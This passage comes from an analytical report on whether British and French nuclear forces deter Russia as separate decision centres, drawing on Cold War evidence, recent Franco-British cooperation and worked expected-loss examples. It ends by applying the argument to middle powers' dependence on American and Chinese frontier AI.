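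Suez resembles the situation a second centre is meant for, because Moscow made its threat when Washington was openly at odds with London and Paris. But the Soviet Union risked very little by making it. It probably had no missile in service that could reach London from Soviet territory, and Bulganin had not committed himself to firing one. A week later General Alfred Gruenther, NATO's American commander, warned publicly that a rocket attack on Britain or France would bring devastating retaliation, so the American guarantee had not disappeared. The episode suggests that a small bomber force does not protect a country from intimidation. It is poor evidence of how Soviet leaders viewed an actual attack on Britain, especially after British missile submarines began their patrols in 1968.

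### Soviet commentary on the French force

In the early 1960s Soviet writers repeatedly warned that any use of the French nuclear force would bring certain and massive retaliation. Wolfe (1965) surveyed this commentary for RAND, an American research institute, in *Soviet Commentary on the French ''Force de Frappe''*. Hoell, who draws on the survey, sees the warnings as a grudging acknowledgement that the force mattered, since they were meant to deter France from using it.

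Wolfe also offered a political explanation. Soviet commentators were fairly restrained in criticising the French force, perhaps because Moscow hoped for better relations with de Gaulle, who was quarrelling with the Americans. In that case the warnings about retaliation were aimed at French public opinion and the alliance's cohesion rather than French military planners. Hoell accepts that both explanations may be true and that the political one is a reason not to read too much into the warnings.

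The warnings are also consistent with a low opinion of the French threat. A Soviet writer who, like McNamara, doubted that a small power would ever fire alone could have published the same warning. The date of the warnings also limits what they show, because France's first nuclear bombers entered service only in the autumn of 1964.

### Exercises and intelligence orders

The CIA (1978) described the usual scenario of Warsaw Pact exercises for a war in western Europe. Tension rises, NATO prepares its forces, and the Soviet side detects this and raises its own readiness. NATO then generally attacks, although in at least one exercise the Soviet side attacked first in response to the build-up. Both sides use only conventional weapons for the first few days. In some versions, NATO takes advantage of a Soviet war with China.

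In this scenario the western opponent is NATO as a whole, while China is a separate power with its own war. Soviet planners could evidently include more than one hostile decision centre in an exercise when they thought it mattered, so the absence of a distinct British or French decision counts against the complication effect. It counts only slightly, because exercises mainly trained staffs to move and supply armies, and an officer practising a Rhine crossing did not need to know whether London would hesitate longer than Washington.

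A study by IDA, an American defence research institute, found a similar pattern in the 1960s. In every Warsaw Pact exercise that American intelligence observed, simulated nuclear use began at the same point as in NATO's own exercises, usually within the first two days. Soviet planners seem to have been following a single NATO timetable. But the study also found that each side watched the other's nuclear exercises and misjudged its capabilities and intentions, so Western conclusions about Soviet officers' thinking warrant some caution.

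Soviet intelligence orders are closer to a private assessment. In February 1983 the KGB told its officers in London to look for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear missile attack, such as unusual night-time activity at government buildings or a sudden demand for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, one of those officers, who was secretly working for Britain, later published the instructions. Moscow clearly thought British officials would know of an attack in advance. But the order concerned a NATO attack, and London was a good place to look for signs of one whether or not the KGB believed Britain might act alone.

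Soviet military spending is just as ambiguous. From the early 1960s the Soviet Union had hundreds of medium-range missiles aimed at western Europe, but they threatened American bases and allied airfields as well as British and French nuclear forces. Moscow's missile defences endangered the British force, though Soviet engineers had designed them chiefly against American missiles. Soviet and Russian negotiators also repeatedly tried to have the two arsenals taken into account in arms talks with Washington, which suggests that they took the weapons seriously but added them to the American total. *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025) traces this issue back to the first strategic arms negotiations.

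### Did the Warsaw Pact plan to spare Britain and France?

A Warsaw Pact map from a 1979 exercise known as "Seven Days to the River Rhine" shows no nuclear strikes on Britain or France. In the scenario, NATO attacks first with nuclear weapons along the Vistula to stop Soviet reinforcements from reaching East Germany, and kills about two million Poles. The Warsaw Pact responds with nuclear strikes on West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark, and its armies advance to the Rhine within a week. The map was in a large collection of Warsaw Pact documents that the Polish defence minister, Radosław Sikorski, opened in November 2005.

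Popular accounts often treat this as proof that independent nuclear forces worked. The National Interest's *Why World War III in Europe During the Cold War Would Have* suggests that Soviet planners left out the two countries "probably because" both had arsenals not tied to the United States. Newspapers in 2005 guessed instead that France might have escaped because it had left NATO's integrated command, and Britain because Soviet commanders did not want to overstretch their armies beyond the Rhine. None of these explanations comes from the planners.

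A more ordinary explanation is that the map covers only part of the war. It came from the archives of the Polish army, which expected to fight in northern Germany, Denmark and the Low Countries. Soviet strategic missiles and long-range bombers would mainly have carried out any attacks on Britain and France, and the Soviet General Staff had no need to show its target lists to Polish officers. The CIA complained in 1978 of a "decided underestimation" of how willing the Soviet Union was to use these strategic forces in the European theatre. Surviving plans from other Warsaw Pact armies are also regional. A Hungarian exercise of 1965 included nuclear strikes on Vienna, Munich and several towns in northern Italy, where Hungarian troops might have fought or faced an attack.

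Sparing Britain would also have exposed Soviet troops to further nuclear attacks by American forces based there. American F-111 bombers that could carry nuclear weapons were stationed at two British airfields, and American missile submarines used a base in Scotland. The map therefore does not establish that Britain or France would have escaped in a real war.

The map shows Britain and France untouched while nuclear weapons devastate their allies. If Soviet planners did leave out the two countries for fear of retaliation, the map fits Gallois's view, that a nuclear force protects only its owner, better than NATO's view that British and French forces help protect the allies too.

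An earlier Czechoslovak war plan, approved in October 1964 and later published by the historian Petr Luňák, gives no sign that France was off limits. Warsaw Pact forces were to reach eastern France on the seventh or eighth day and then continue towards Lyon. France had very few nuclear bombers then, so the plan cannot show how Soviet planners judged the much larger French force of the 1970s.

A more basic limitation is that all these scenarios show how the Warsaw Pact might have fought after deterrence had failed, so they do not show what risks Soviet leaders would have weighed before deciding to start a war. The scenarios generally start with a NATO attack, and in the Polish exercise NATO has already used nuclear weapons.

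### What Russian military writers say

RAND Europe's *Evolving Russian perceptions of the British and French nuclear deterrents* (2025), commissioned by the British Ministry of Defence, is the broadest recent study of the subject. It reviews what Russian military experts published between 2010 and 2024 and finds that they rarely discussed the British and French forces as part of NATO's nuclear deterrence. They concentrated on the American arsenal and tended to see NATO as an instrument of American policy, although their focus on the United States has begun to weaken.

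Russian experts have taken Britain's nuclear weapons seriously but doubted their independence. *Can More British and French Nuclear Cooperation Help Deter Russia?* (Wolford, Black and van Hooft, 2025) quotes a Russian military publication as saying that the British force "guarantees unacceptable damage to any aggressor". Oleg Prikhodko of the Russian Academy of Sciences wrote in 2021 that Britain's need for American equipment "firmly binds Britain to American strategic interests for many years to come". In 2017 a writer at a Moscow institute of international relations argued that the British bomb had done less to change the balance of power than to raise Britain's standing with its Western allies.

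Wolford and colleagues think Russian analysts confuse industrial dependence with a lack of control over the weapons. But a Russian analyst who accepts that the Prime Minister has operational control, and that Britain can therefore fire alone, could still doubt, as Davis does, that it would do so against American wishes.

Russian writers described France almost the other way round.

| Russian experts' usual view, 2010–2024 | Britain | France |
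|---|---|---|
| Could it do unacceptable damage? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it independent of Washington? | Doubtful, technically and politically | Yes, to a high degree |
| Is its force aimed at Russia? | Yes, through NATO | Not seen as a direct threat |

Russian experts regarded French leaders as friendlier to Russia than British or American ones, and they knew France stayed out of NATO's nuclear planning. One described President Macron as probably the only major European politician who did not publicly treat Russia as a pariah. The complication effect requires a force that is independent and likely to act in a European war. On this evidence, Russian experts doubted whether Britain's force was independent and whether France would act in such a war.

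Russian writers did not all agree about the French force. One, at a social science institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, thought that French vital interests could be "interpreted extremely broadly", even to include France's international obligations. Wolford and colleagues conclude that Russian military thinkers probably already saw the French force as protecting other countries in practice. They also find that these thinkers did not see it as threatening Russia. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless different writers held different views.

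The reassessment since 2025 mainly concerns France. Macron's offers to discuss protecting other Europeans surprised Russian observers, who probably now give France more weight in their nuclear calculations. Alexandra Ermina, who teaches at the Russian defence ministry's Military University, argued in the army newspaper *Red Star* that France was departing from de Gaulle's tradition of strategic ambiguity. Wolford and colleagues name no Russian writer who now considers the British force more independent. They also doubt that Britain's purchase of F-35A aircraft to carry American bombs will change many minds, because it is another sign that Britain relies on the United States.

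The study covers published work, and Russian officers who prepare war plans may think differently from those who write articles. Censorship and career interests also affect what Russian experts publish. One reason to trust the findings is that they contradict the position of the study's sponsor, the British Ministry of Defence. The ministry has told NATO since the 1970s that Britain is a separate centre of decision, but RAND Europe reported that Russian experts largely disagreed.

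### Russia's doctrine of November 2024

On 19 November 2024 President Putin approved a new version of Russia's policy on nuclear deterrence. Russia now says it will treat aggression by any member of a military coalition as aggression by the whole coalition. It also says it will treat an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear power as a joint attack by both. The second provision was plainly a warning to the countries arming Ukraine, which had just received American permission to fire longer-range missiles into Russia.

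Such provisions concern blame, and a government can blame a whole alliance for one member's action while still expecting its members to make different decisions. But the provisions can reduce the benefit of separate decision centres in two ways. First, planners who habitually treat NATO as one opponent may also assume that it will make one decision. In the earlier worked example, that assumption cut the attacker's expected loss from 107.6 units to 86, below the expected gain of 100.

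The declared policy also gives other allies a reason to restrain Britain. If Russia might answer a lone British strike by attacking Germany, Poland or American bases, the German, Polish and American governments will press Britain not to fire. Suppose this pressure reduces the chance of British retaliation from 10 to 3 per cent. The attacker's expected loss then falls to 88.3 units (80 + 0.92 × 0.03 × 300), which makes attacking worthwhile.

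Carrying out the threat would be much less attractive for Russia than making it. If Russia answered a British strike by attacking American forces, the United States would probably join in, and Russia's losses from that one British decision would rise from 300 to 1,300 units. Even with a 3 per cent chance of British retaliation, Russia's expected loss would be about 116, enough to deter it. The policy therefore weakens deterrence if it makes NATO governments restrain one another, but strengthens it if Russian leaders really intend to treat every ally as responsible.

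Russian leaders' habit of seeing NATO as an American instrument could be especially dangerous if the United States withdrew from Europe. They might then dismiss Britain too, when its independent decision mattered most.

### Reactions to European nuclear cooperation

When Macron reopened the debate about French protection for Europe in March 2025, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov quickly called his remarks a threat to Russia. After Britain and France signed the Northwood Declaration in July, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia would take their cooperation into account in its political and military planning. Wolford and colleagues report that he referred to the "aggregate potential" of the two arsenals.

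Ryabkov's phrase supports only part of NATO's argument. It implies that Moscow considers the weapons significant. But he was adding the arsenals together, whereas NATO claims that Moscow must worry about two separate decisions. He also had a political reason to object, since Russian officials who hope to discourage European nuclear cooperation will describe it as dangerous whether or not it worries the General Staff.

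Russian military activity is harder to interpret. According to *The bear with the bomb*, a policy brief from the European Council on Foreign Relations, Russia moved nuclear warheads to Belarus in May 2026 and held joint exercises there. These drills and a three-day exercise of Russia's own nuclear forces together involved 64,000 personnel and more than 200 missile launchers. They took place two months after Macron announced forward deterrence, but Russia had been practising with Belarus since 2024, and the war in Ukraine gave it other reasons to display nuclear strength.

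Russia has acted more carefully than it has spoken. Freedman (2025), in *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent*, observes that Russia's opponents have crossed supposed red lines and that Moscow has looked for non-nuclear ways to show its displeasure. In November 2024, after Ukraine fired American and British missiles into Russia, Putin claimed a right to strike military facilities in the countries that had supplied such weapons. But he responded by firing a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

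Britain and France gave Ukraine long-range cruise missiles in 2023, some months before the United States supplied comparable weapons, and Russia attacked neither country. Russia also did not openly attack Poland or Romania, which have no nuclear weapons, although large quantities of military aid passed through both. NATO membership, and the American guarantee that comes with it, explains Russia's restraint towards all four countries. The British and French nuclear forces may have added to that restraint, but the comparison gives no sign of a separate effect.

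### Seventy years without an attack

The longer record has the same problem. The Soviet Union never attacked a NATO member, and Russia has not launched an open military attack on one. American nuclear weapons, the American troops in Germany and the fear of another world war may each have been enough to prevent an attack. Or Soviet leaders may never have wanted to conquer western Europe.

The absence of an attack on NATO is only weak evidence that British and French nuclear forces strengthen deterrence, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. If the annual chance of an attack were 1 per cent without any effect from these forces, and 0.5 per cent if they halved the danger, the probability of seventy years without an attack would be about 49 per cent and 70 per cent respectively. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should then be only 59 per cent confident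 that the forces helped. If the American guarantee had already reduced the annual chance to 0.1 per cent, seventy years without an attack would be almost equally likely with or without the British and French forces, and the record would provide very little evidence either way.

A Soviet General Staff paper that advised against attacking West Germany because London or Paris might fire would be much stronger evidence than decades of peace, and so would one that dismissed the possibility. Historians have found no such paper in the archives of the former Warsaw Pact allies. If one exists, it is probably in Moscow, where most of the General Staff's nuclear planning records remain closed.

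## Coordination without shared control, and deterrence without the United States

Russian experts have doubted that Britain would fire its nuclear weapons without American approval and that France would fire its own to defend allies. The two governments have been planning together more closely since July 2025, which could make both actions seem more likely to Moscow. Closer planning could also lead Russian leaders to expect a single European response, leaving them one decision to predict instead of two.

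### Three ways to organise two forces

Britain and France could keep their forces entirely separate, coordinate them while each government decides for itself, or create a common force with a single decision. Suppose the United States stays out of a war in Europe and, using invented figures, that each country would retaliate in 10 cases out of 100 and inflict 300 units of damage. If both fire, the damage totals 600 units, because neither force is large enough to make the other's strike irrelevant.

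| Arrangement | Chance of any retaliation | Damage to Russia if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions, unrelated to each other | 19 per cent | Usually 300 | 60 |
| Separate decisions that always turn out the same | 10 per cent | 600 | 60 |
| Common force, one leader decides | 10 per cent | 600 | 60 |
| Common force, both governments must agree | 1 per cent | 600 | 6 |

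Retaliation is more likely when the two decisions are unrelated, but more destructive when they are coordinated. Unrelated decisions are therefore the greater threat to a Russian leader who dreads any nuclear strike, though one who thinks Russia could survive losing a few cities has more to fear from a combined strike. Missile defences also reduce the damage from a lone strike by a larger proportion than the damage from a combined one. If Russian interceptors could prevent 150 units of damage from any attack, a lone strike would inflict 150 units and a combined strike 450. The expected loss would then be 31.5 units with unrelated decisions and 45 with identical ones.

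Complete separation removes any risk of deadlock, but neither government can then control the other's escalation. France might fire while Britain was negotiating a ceasefire, which is McNamara's old objection applied to these two countries. Secrecy between allies can also cause accidents. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, and neither crew had known the other was there.

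Two governments that coordinate can agree in peacetime on targets, on how to warn each other and on what they would tell Moscow. If they disagree in a crisis, they lose time, but neither can stop the other from firing. However, years of joint planning may make each reluctant to act alone, which would lower the chance of retaliation from 19 per cent towards 10.

A common force that needed both British and French consent would give the two governments the tightest control over escalation but also the greatest risk of deadlock, because an attacker could block its use by frightening only one of them. Letting one leader fire for everyone would avoid deadlock but reduce Europe's decision centres from two to one. Edward Heath, later British prime minister, suggested in 1967 that Britain and France might hold their forces "in trusteeship for Europe as a whole". Freedman points out that this required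 a united political authority for western Europe. No such authority exists in 2026, and Hoell expects consensus on using a common nuclear force to be difficult unless Europe becomes a federation.

### What Britain and France have agreed

London and Paris have chosen to coordinate while keeping their decisions separate. The UK and French governments' *Northwood Declaration* (2025) states that their forces "are independent, but can be coordinated". The two governments set up a Nuclear Steering Group, led by the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office, to coordinate policy, capabilities and operations. They also agreed that there was "no extreme threat to Europe that would not prompt a response" from both. Hoell considers this a strong commitment but notes that the response need not be nuclear. The two governments also did not promise to respond in the same way.

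The group first met in Paris on 10 December 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration* (2025), its members also watched Poker, a demonstration of France's airborne nuclear force that no foreign officials had seen before.

President Macron (2026), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, set out forward deterrence on 2 March at the Île Longue submarine base. He also announced what CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026) describes as the first increase in French warheads since 1992. He ruled out sharing the decision to fire, its planning or its execution, and said that France alone would define its vital interests. Partners can join exercises, support French nuclear operations with conventional forces and temporarily host parts of the French strategic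 forces. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, therefore denies that France is offering a nuclear umbrella. She notes that the principles have not changed since the 1972 defence white paper.

Macron also declined to give a guarantee in the strict sense, arguing that a rigid one would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. His refusal leaves both Moscow and Warsaw uncertain, whereas Healey had thought that allies needed far more certainty than the Russians did. The speech was still meant partly to reassure allies. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) identifies preventing proliferation as another purpose, since allies with a stake in French deterrence have less reason to build their own weapons.

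Britain welcomed the proposals and repeated in the Cabinet Office's *Statement by the United Kingdom on UK-France nuclear policy and cooperation* (2026) that its force remained declared to the defence of NATO. Freedman thinks British and French policy end up similar, because Britain can still withhold its force and France accepts that its interests may include defending allies.

On 20 and 21 October 2026 British aircraft took part in a French nuclear exercise for the first time. According to Defence24's *Britain escorts French nuclear strike. Nine more European allies could follow* (2026), French Rafales from Saint-Dizier simulated a nuclear strike while Royal Air Force Typhoons protected them from enemy fighters. French aircraft had traditionally done both jobs. Catherine Vautrin, the French armed forces minister, said in a statement quoted in The News International's *UK, France hold first-ever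 joint nuclear exercise amid Russia tensions*, "Having independent nuclear forces does not preclude coordination."

The exercise, codenamed Rummy, suggests that coordination could eventually limit independence. If France came to rely on British escorts, Britain could stop a French air strike by refusing to provide them. Britain has no such veto for now, because France can supply its own escorts and French submarines need none.

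The steering group issued a further statement from London on 10 November. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026), the group thought it important for adversaries to know that if they threatened either country's vital interests, they would face "the combined strength of both forces". Social Mag (2026), a French news site, concluded that French nuclear forces now protect British interests and vice versa. This goes beyond the official text, in which both deterrents remain independent and neither government promises to use its nuclear weapons on the other's behalf.

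The phrase implies that Moscow should expect both forces or neither, as in the second row of the table. Using both forces together helps against missile defences, but linking the decisions gives up some of the uncertainty that unrelated decisions create. The November statement also covers only the vital interests of Britain and France, where retaliation was already most believable, whereas the 2025 declaration covered extreme threats to Europe. The November statement would apply to an attack on Lithuania only if London or Paris judged that its own vital interests were at stake.

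### More airfields, but no more deciders

The steering group also credited forward deterrence with having "further complicated the calculus of potential adversaries". NATO had used similar words in 2016 about separate centres of decision. Macron, however, was describing the dispersal of French aircraft across Europe, which he compared to an archipelago and said would complicate adversaries' calculations. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, Vautrin likewise speaks of "additional strategic dilemmas" for an adversary. Dispersal would give Russian planners more airfields to attack, but the French president would still be the only French decision-maker whose choices they had to predict.

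Dispersal could indirectly affect that prediction, because a Russian attack on a Polish base that killed French crews would give the French president a stronger reason to respond, much as American troops in Germany tied Washington to that country's defence. According to Fayet, France plans temporary deployments without permanent storage or any change in its chain of command, and some newspapers misread this as a plan to station nuclear weapons abroad. A host country could refuse to receive the aircraft, but it would have no say over whether France fired.

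Ten countries had joined the initiative by October 2026: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland. Defence24 reports that it is still undecided which allies will host French strategic aircraft. None of the three Baltic states had joined, although Freedman mentions them as a place where Russia might achieve local superiority.

France and its partners have yet to settle how they would control escalation. Macron kept the option of a nuclear warning, which France would give only once, to show that a conflict had changed in nature. He reserved that decision for France too, though a warning shot in eastern Europe could lead Russia to retaliate against the nearest country. Hoell lists this among the "thorny questions" for France's talks with its allies. France has promised to discuss threats, intelligence and escalation with each partner, especially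 the conventional phase of a war. Fayet hopes the talks will also cover scenarios for nuclear use, but thinks allies may object to France's sole right to define its vital interests.

### If the American guarantee ended

Britain and France present their cooperation as an addition to American protection. Hoell asks what would remain of the case for second decision centres if that protection ended. An American government might lose the will to defend its allies, or its arsenal might be too small to deter Russia and China at once. Moscow would still have to worry about what Washington might decide if the arsenal were overstretched, but not if the will were gone. Hoell concentrates on the loss of will.

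He thinks the complication effect partly survives, because even a small arsenal poses a nuclear risk that an aggressor cannot calculate. In the example above, the British and French threats together impose an expected loss of 60 units on Russia. That would deter an attack worth 50 units to Russia but not one worth 100. To deter the larger attack, each government would have to be willing to retaliate in about 17 cases out of 100 instead of 10.

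Hoell argues that the survivability claim reverses without American protection, because the British and French forces that had made a disarming first strike harder would themselves be vulnerable to one. If Russia has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the American submarines and a 20 per cent chance of destroying each European force, as assumed earlier, losing American protection would raise its chance of destroying every force protecting Europe from 0.04 to 4 per cent. Success would also be worth more to Russia, because Europe would have no nuclear weapons left with which to reply.

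The claim still holds in part, however, because two forces are harder to destroy than one, and Hoell himself describes missile submarines as "exceptionally hard to track". His warning applies better to ports and airfields, and is a good reason for France to disperse its aircraft.

If the United States abandoned its allies, the two forces would no longer be a hedge and would have to deter Russia by themselves. Hoell doubts that they could, partly because they mainly threaten cities and Russia has tolerated heavy casualties in Ukraine. They also can't attack as wide a range of military targets as American forces can, and after a limited exchange they would have few weapons left for bargaining. The comparison with Ukraine is weak evidence, because a government that accepts soldiers' deaths over several years may still fear suddenly losing Moscow.

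Hoell concludes that McNamara's specific warnings gain force without American protection. But he rejects McNamara's overall verdict against independent forces, because it assumed that the United States would protect Europe. Without that protection, Europeans have to compare an imperfect deterrent with none. Hoell also thinks history shows that small forces would create enough uncertainty to retain deterrent value even then. This goes beyond his evidence, which comes from decades when the American guarantee was in place. Earlier in the study, he writes that the jury is "still out" on whether small forces can deter a nuclear superpower without that guarantee.

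### Freedman's narrower task

Freedman was more confident in mid-2025 because he was considering an easier task for the two forces. Britain and France were proposing to send troops to Ukraine after a peace deal and had failed to obtain a clear American promise of support. He argued that the war was putting more weight on their nuclear forces, "but in this specific context it is weight they can bear". The forces would serve as a reminder to Russia that nuclear threats against the two countries or their troops could bring substantial retaliation. Britain and France would have a direct stake in responding, and Russia would be risking its cities for a limited gain.

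Freedman also assumed that the American commitment, though doubtful, still had some deterrent effect. Even a small effect matters a great deal. In the earlier example, the American threat alone needed a 10 per cent chance of retaliation to deter an attack. If Britain and France would impose an expected loss of 60 units on the attacker whenever America stays out, a chance of about 4.3 per cent is enough.

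Pranay Vaddi and Vipin Narang, both former American officials, argued that only the United States has an arsenal large enough to protect allies. Freedman replies that Washington built so many weapons because of its arms race with Moscow and because its air force wanted to cover every possible target. Vaddi and Narang also feared that Russia might use a few nuclear weapons on allied territory. Britain and France, which have mainly strategic forces, would risk an overwhelming attack if they retaliated, and might prefer to stay out. Freedman answers that this scenario assumes that Russia has beaten Ukraine and that Europe has neglected its conventional forces. He wants those forces to be strong enough that Europeans never need to consider using nuclear weapons first.

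That is a good answer only if his conditions hold, and Fayet found little progress on conventional weapons by April 2026. A European long-range missile project begun in 2024 had produced letters of intent and working groups but no weapon, and a Franco-German early-warning project had barely started. Freedman accepts that the British and French forces cannot fully replace the American ones, so his disagreement with Hoell is more about which situation to plan for than about what the forces can do.

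### Designs for a European deterrent

In March 2025 the historian James Cameron proposed an Anglo-French nuclear force for deterrence without the United States, in an essay called "Eurodeterrent". Freedman cites it in support of combining nuclear forces with stronger conventional defences, including long-range precision weapons. Because Britain and France already have nuclear weapons, an arrangement between them would avoid further proliferation, and only two governments would have to agree. It would preserve two decision centres only if each country kept command of its own weapons.

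Hoell describes larger schemes. The German strategist Maximilian Terhalle proposed an integrated fleet that Britain and France would lead at first and Germany and Poland would later help to provide. Jacques Lanxade and Klaus Naumann, former heads of the French and German armed forces, and two other writers called for a British, French and German nuclear umbrella alongside the American one. They wanted all of it under NATO's supreme commander in Europe. That officer has always been an American, so the scheme offers little protection against an American withdrawal.

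Hoell prefers agreements under which neighbouring nuclear powers would specialise. British and French submarines would threaten Russian cities, French aircraft would deliver nuclear warnings, and German weapons would threaten troops and supply centres near the front. Together they would have more options than any of them could afford alone. But they would also depend on one another. If Berlin refused to fire, London and Paris would lose the means of attacking those military targets. Germany would also have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or renegotiate its obligations.

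### The French election of 2027

France will hold the first round of its presidential election on 18 April 2027 and the second on 2 May. Macron cannot seek another consecutive term. His successor could abandon forward deterrence without any ally's consent, under the same rule that lets a French president fire nuclear weapons without waiting for allies.

The Rassemblement National, a far-right party with a plausible chance of winning the presidency, proposed a constitutional ban on sharing French nuclear forces with neighbouring countries, according to a February 2023 press report that Hoell cites. Hoell thinks this would outlaw extended deterrence. That would depend largely on the wording, since Macron has shared neither the weapons nor the decision to use them. But a hostile president could end the deployments and consultations without a constitutional amendment.

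Fayet is more hopeful. She found that the speech had preserved a relative political consensus in France, despite strong criticism beforehand, and thought the policy might last. But she wrote a month after the speech and a year before the election. France has since opened formal nuclear consultations with Belgium and the Netherlands, though a new president could let them lapse. Partner governments can change too. Hoell notes that Alternative für Deutschland, a German party opposed to NATO, performed strongly in the 2025 federal election and might one day join a government.

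A hedge against the loss of the American guarantee is useful only if it does not fail at the same time. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a future American president would refuse to defend Europe and a 30 per cent chance that a French president would. If the two are unrelated, the chance that both would refuse is 6 per cent. If both were elected because of the same nationalist mood, it could be as high as 20 per cent, and France would then provide no insurance. Britain might still be willing to help, but Freedman expects its force to run into difficulties about six months after a break with Washington.

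Hoell recommends treaties, integrated commands and forward-deployed forces that could survive a change of government. An integrated command with authority over firing would bring back the shared decision that Macron refused and the risk of deadlock. Treaties and regular deployments would carry less of this risk, because they make withdrawal politically difficult without giving another government a veto.

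### South Korea as a test

South Korea relies on American nuclear protection, so a nuclear force of its own would make it a second decision centre in Asia. Part of the European argument would then apply, because North Korea would have to predict decisions in Seoul as well as in Washington. Seoul would be defending its own country, so Gallois's doubts about retaliating for an ally would not arise. Hoell adds that the South's economy is more than 50 times the size of the North's. The prospect of an arms race might therefore persuade Pyongyang to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons.

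The political conditions are much less favourable than they were in Europe. The United States came to accept the British and French forces once they existed, but in the 1970s it told South Korea to end a secret nuclear programme or lose the alliance. According to Hoell, nuclear consultation between the United States and South Korea became substantial only in 2023, whereas NATO's Nuclear Planning Group dates from the 1960s.

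If South Korea built a bomb, it could therefore lose the American guarantee that the bomb was supposed to reinforce. With the values used for Europe, an attacker's expected loss would then fall from the 80 units threatened by the United States to the 30 threatened by a small national force. Hoell thinks new Asian decision centres might be less catastrophic than most experts assume if they support the American guarantee, but he still considers strengthening that guarantee the least bad option.

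## What the argument implies for independent AI decision centres

South Korea's choice between building its own bomb and seeking a better American guarantee has a counterpart in artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, comes almost entirely from American and Chinese companies, so other countries can lose access when a foreign government objects. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers, including Americans.

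The National Law Review describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had given institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). It had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

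### Who can decide about frontier AI

An independent AI decision centre is a state or bloc that can develop, deploy or halt frontier AI without another's consent. The term does not refer to an AI system that makes nuclear decisions. The United States and China qualify. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* estimates that they host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from all other countries combined. Chatham House defines AI middle powers as countries that cannot compete with these two but try to influence how AI develops. On that definition, no middle power is an independent centre at the frontier.

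Private companies complicate the definition. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) recalls that Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area. Ukraine could not compel him to activate it. The American order of June 2026 shows that the US government can overrule an American AI company within hours, but a middle power that relies on the same company cannot overrule either the company or the US government.

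Middle powers do have a more limited kind of independence. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with enough computers can then run a copy that neither the developer nor its government can switch off. A state can therefore deploy such a model without being able to develop one. Britain is in a similar position with Trident, because it can fire the missiles without American consent but could not easily replace them, although the writers on AI sovereignty do not draw this parallel. A downloaded model will keep working after a cut-off, but newer models will overtake it.

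### What such a centre could deter

A nuclear force deters by threatening an attacker with losses, whereas a home-grown AI model deters mainly by reducing what a stronger power could gain from coercion. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. Suppose Washington demands a trade concession that would cost Europe 100 units and threatens to cut off Europe's access to AI, which would cost it 120. Europe would do better to give in. If a fallback model reduced the cost of the cut-off to 40 units, Europe could refuse, and Washington would have little reason to make the threat.

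This reasoning assumes the stronger power is trying to coerce someone. In *The Moonshot*, an essay written days after the June order, Leicht (2026) argues that the administration acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and did not seriously consider the effect on its allies. If so, no allied capability could have deterred the order. A fallback would still have limited the damage, so the best argument for a fallback is the insurance argument that British officials made for Polaris and Trident.

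A fallback gives less protection against attack by a stronger AI power, because the newest models may find software flaws that older ones miss. Leicht says in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that middle powers' safety from AI-powered threats depends on access to the best foreign defensive systems. Britain and France could still threaten nuclear retaliation if an attack endangered their survival, but AI might eventually weaken that threat too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a possible "transparent ocean" in which AI reveals where missile submarines are. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* adds that a country with an AI lead might build military infrastructure so cheaply that a disarming first strike became realistic. Both possibilities are speculative. If either came true, a government that had fallen behind in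 AI could lose its independent nuclear decision centre as well.

### Latency, a joint project or alignment

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) make the most direct attempt to derive an AI policy from nuclear strategy. They compare Europe with Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the plutonium, industry and expertise to build them fairly quickly. They argue that Europe needs similar "AI latency", the ability to produce a good enough model in a crisis without competing at the frontier in normal times.

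Ward-Jackson and McBride propose a coalition of willing countries that would practise adapting open-weight models, share computers and data, train specialists, and learn to switch routinely between suppliers. Its members would agree in advance what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions, because Ward-Jackson and McBride fear paralysis if that debate starts only after a cut-off. They want an equivalent of Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause. A shared trigger would carry the same risk of deadlock as a common European nuclear force, though any member could still run a downloaded model by itself.

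Leicht sets out what a full frontier project would require, but acknowledges that some readers will take his plan as proof that it could never work. No single middle power could pay for it, and he expects the United States to pressure the participants through trade and security cooperation. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Because Britain, Japan and South Korea need American protection, he doubts they would reliably join. Washington could also offer a member data centres and exemptions from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money, staff and computers in advance.

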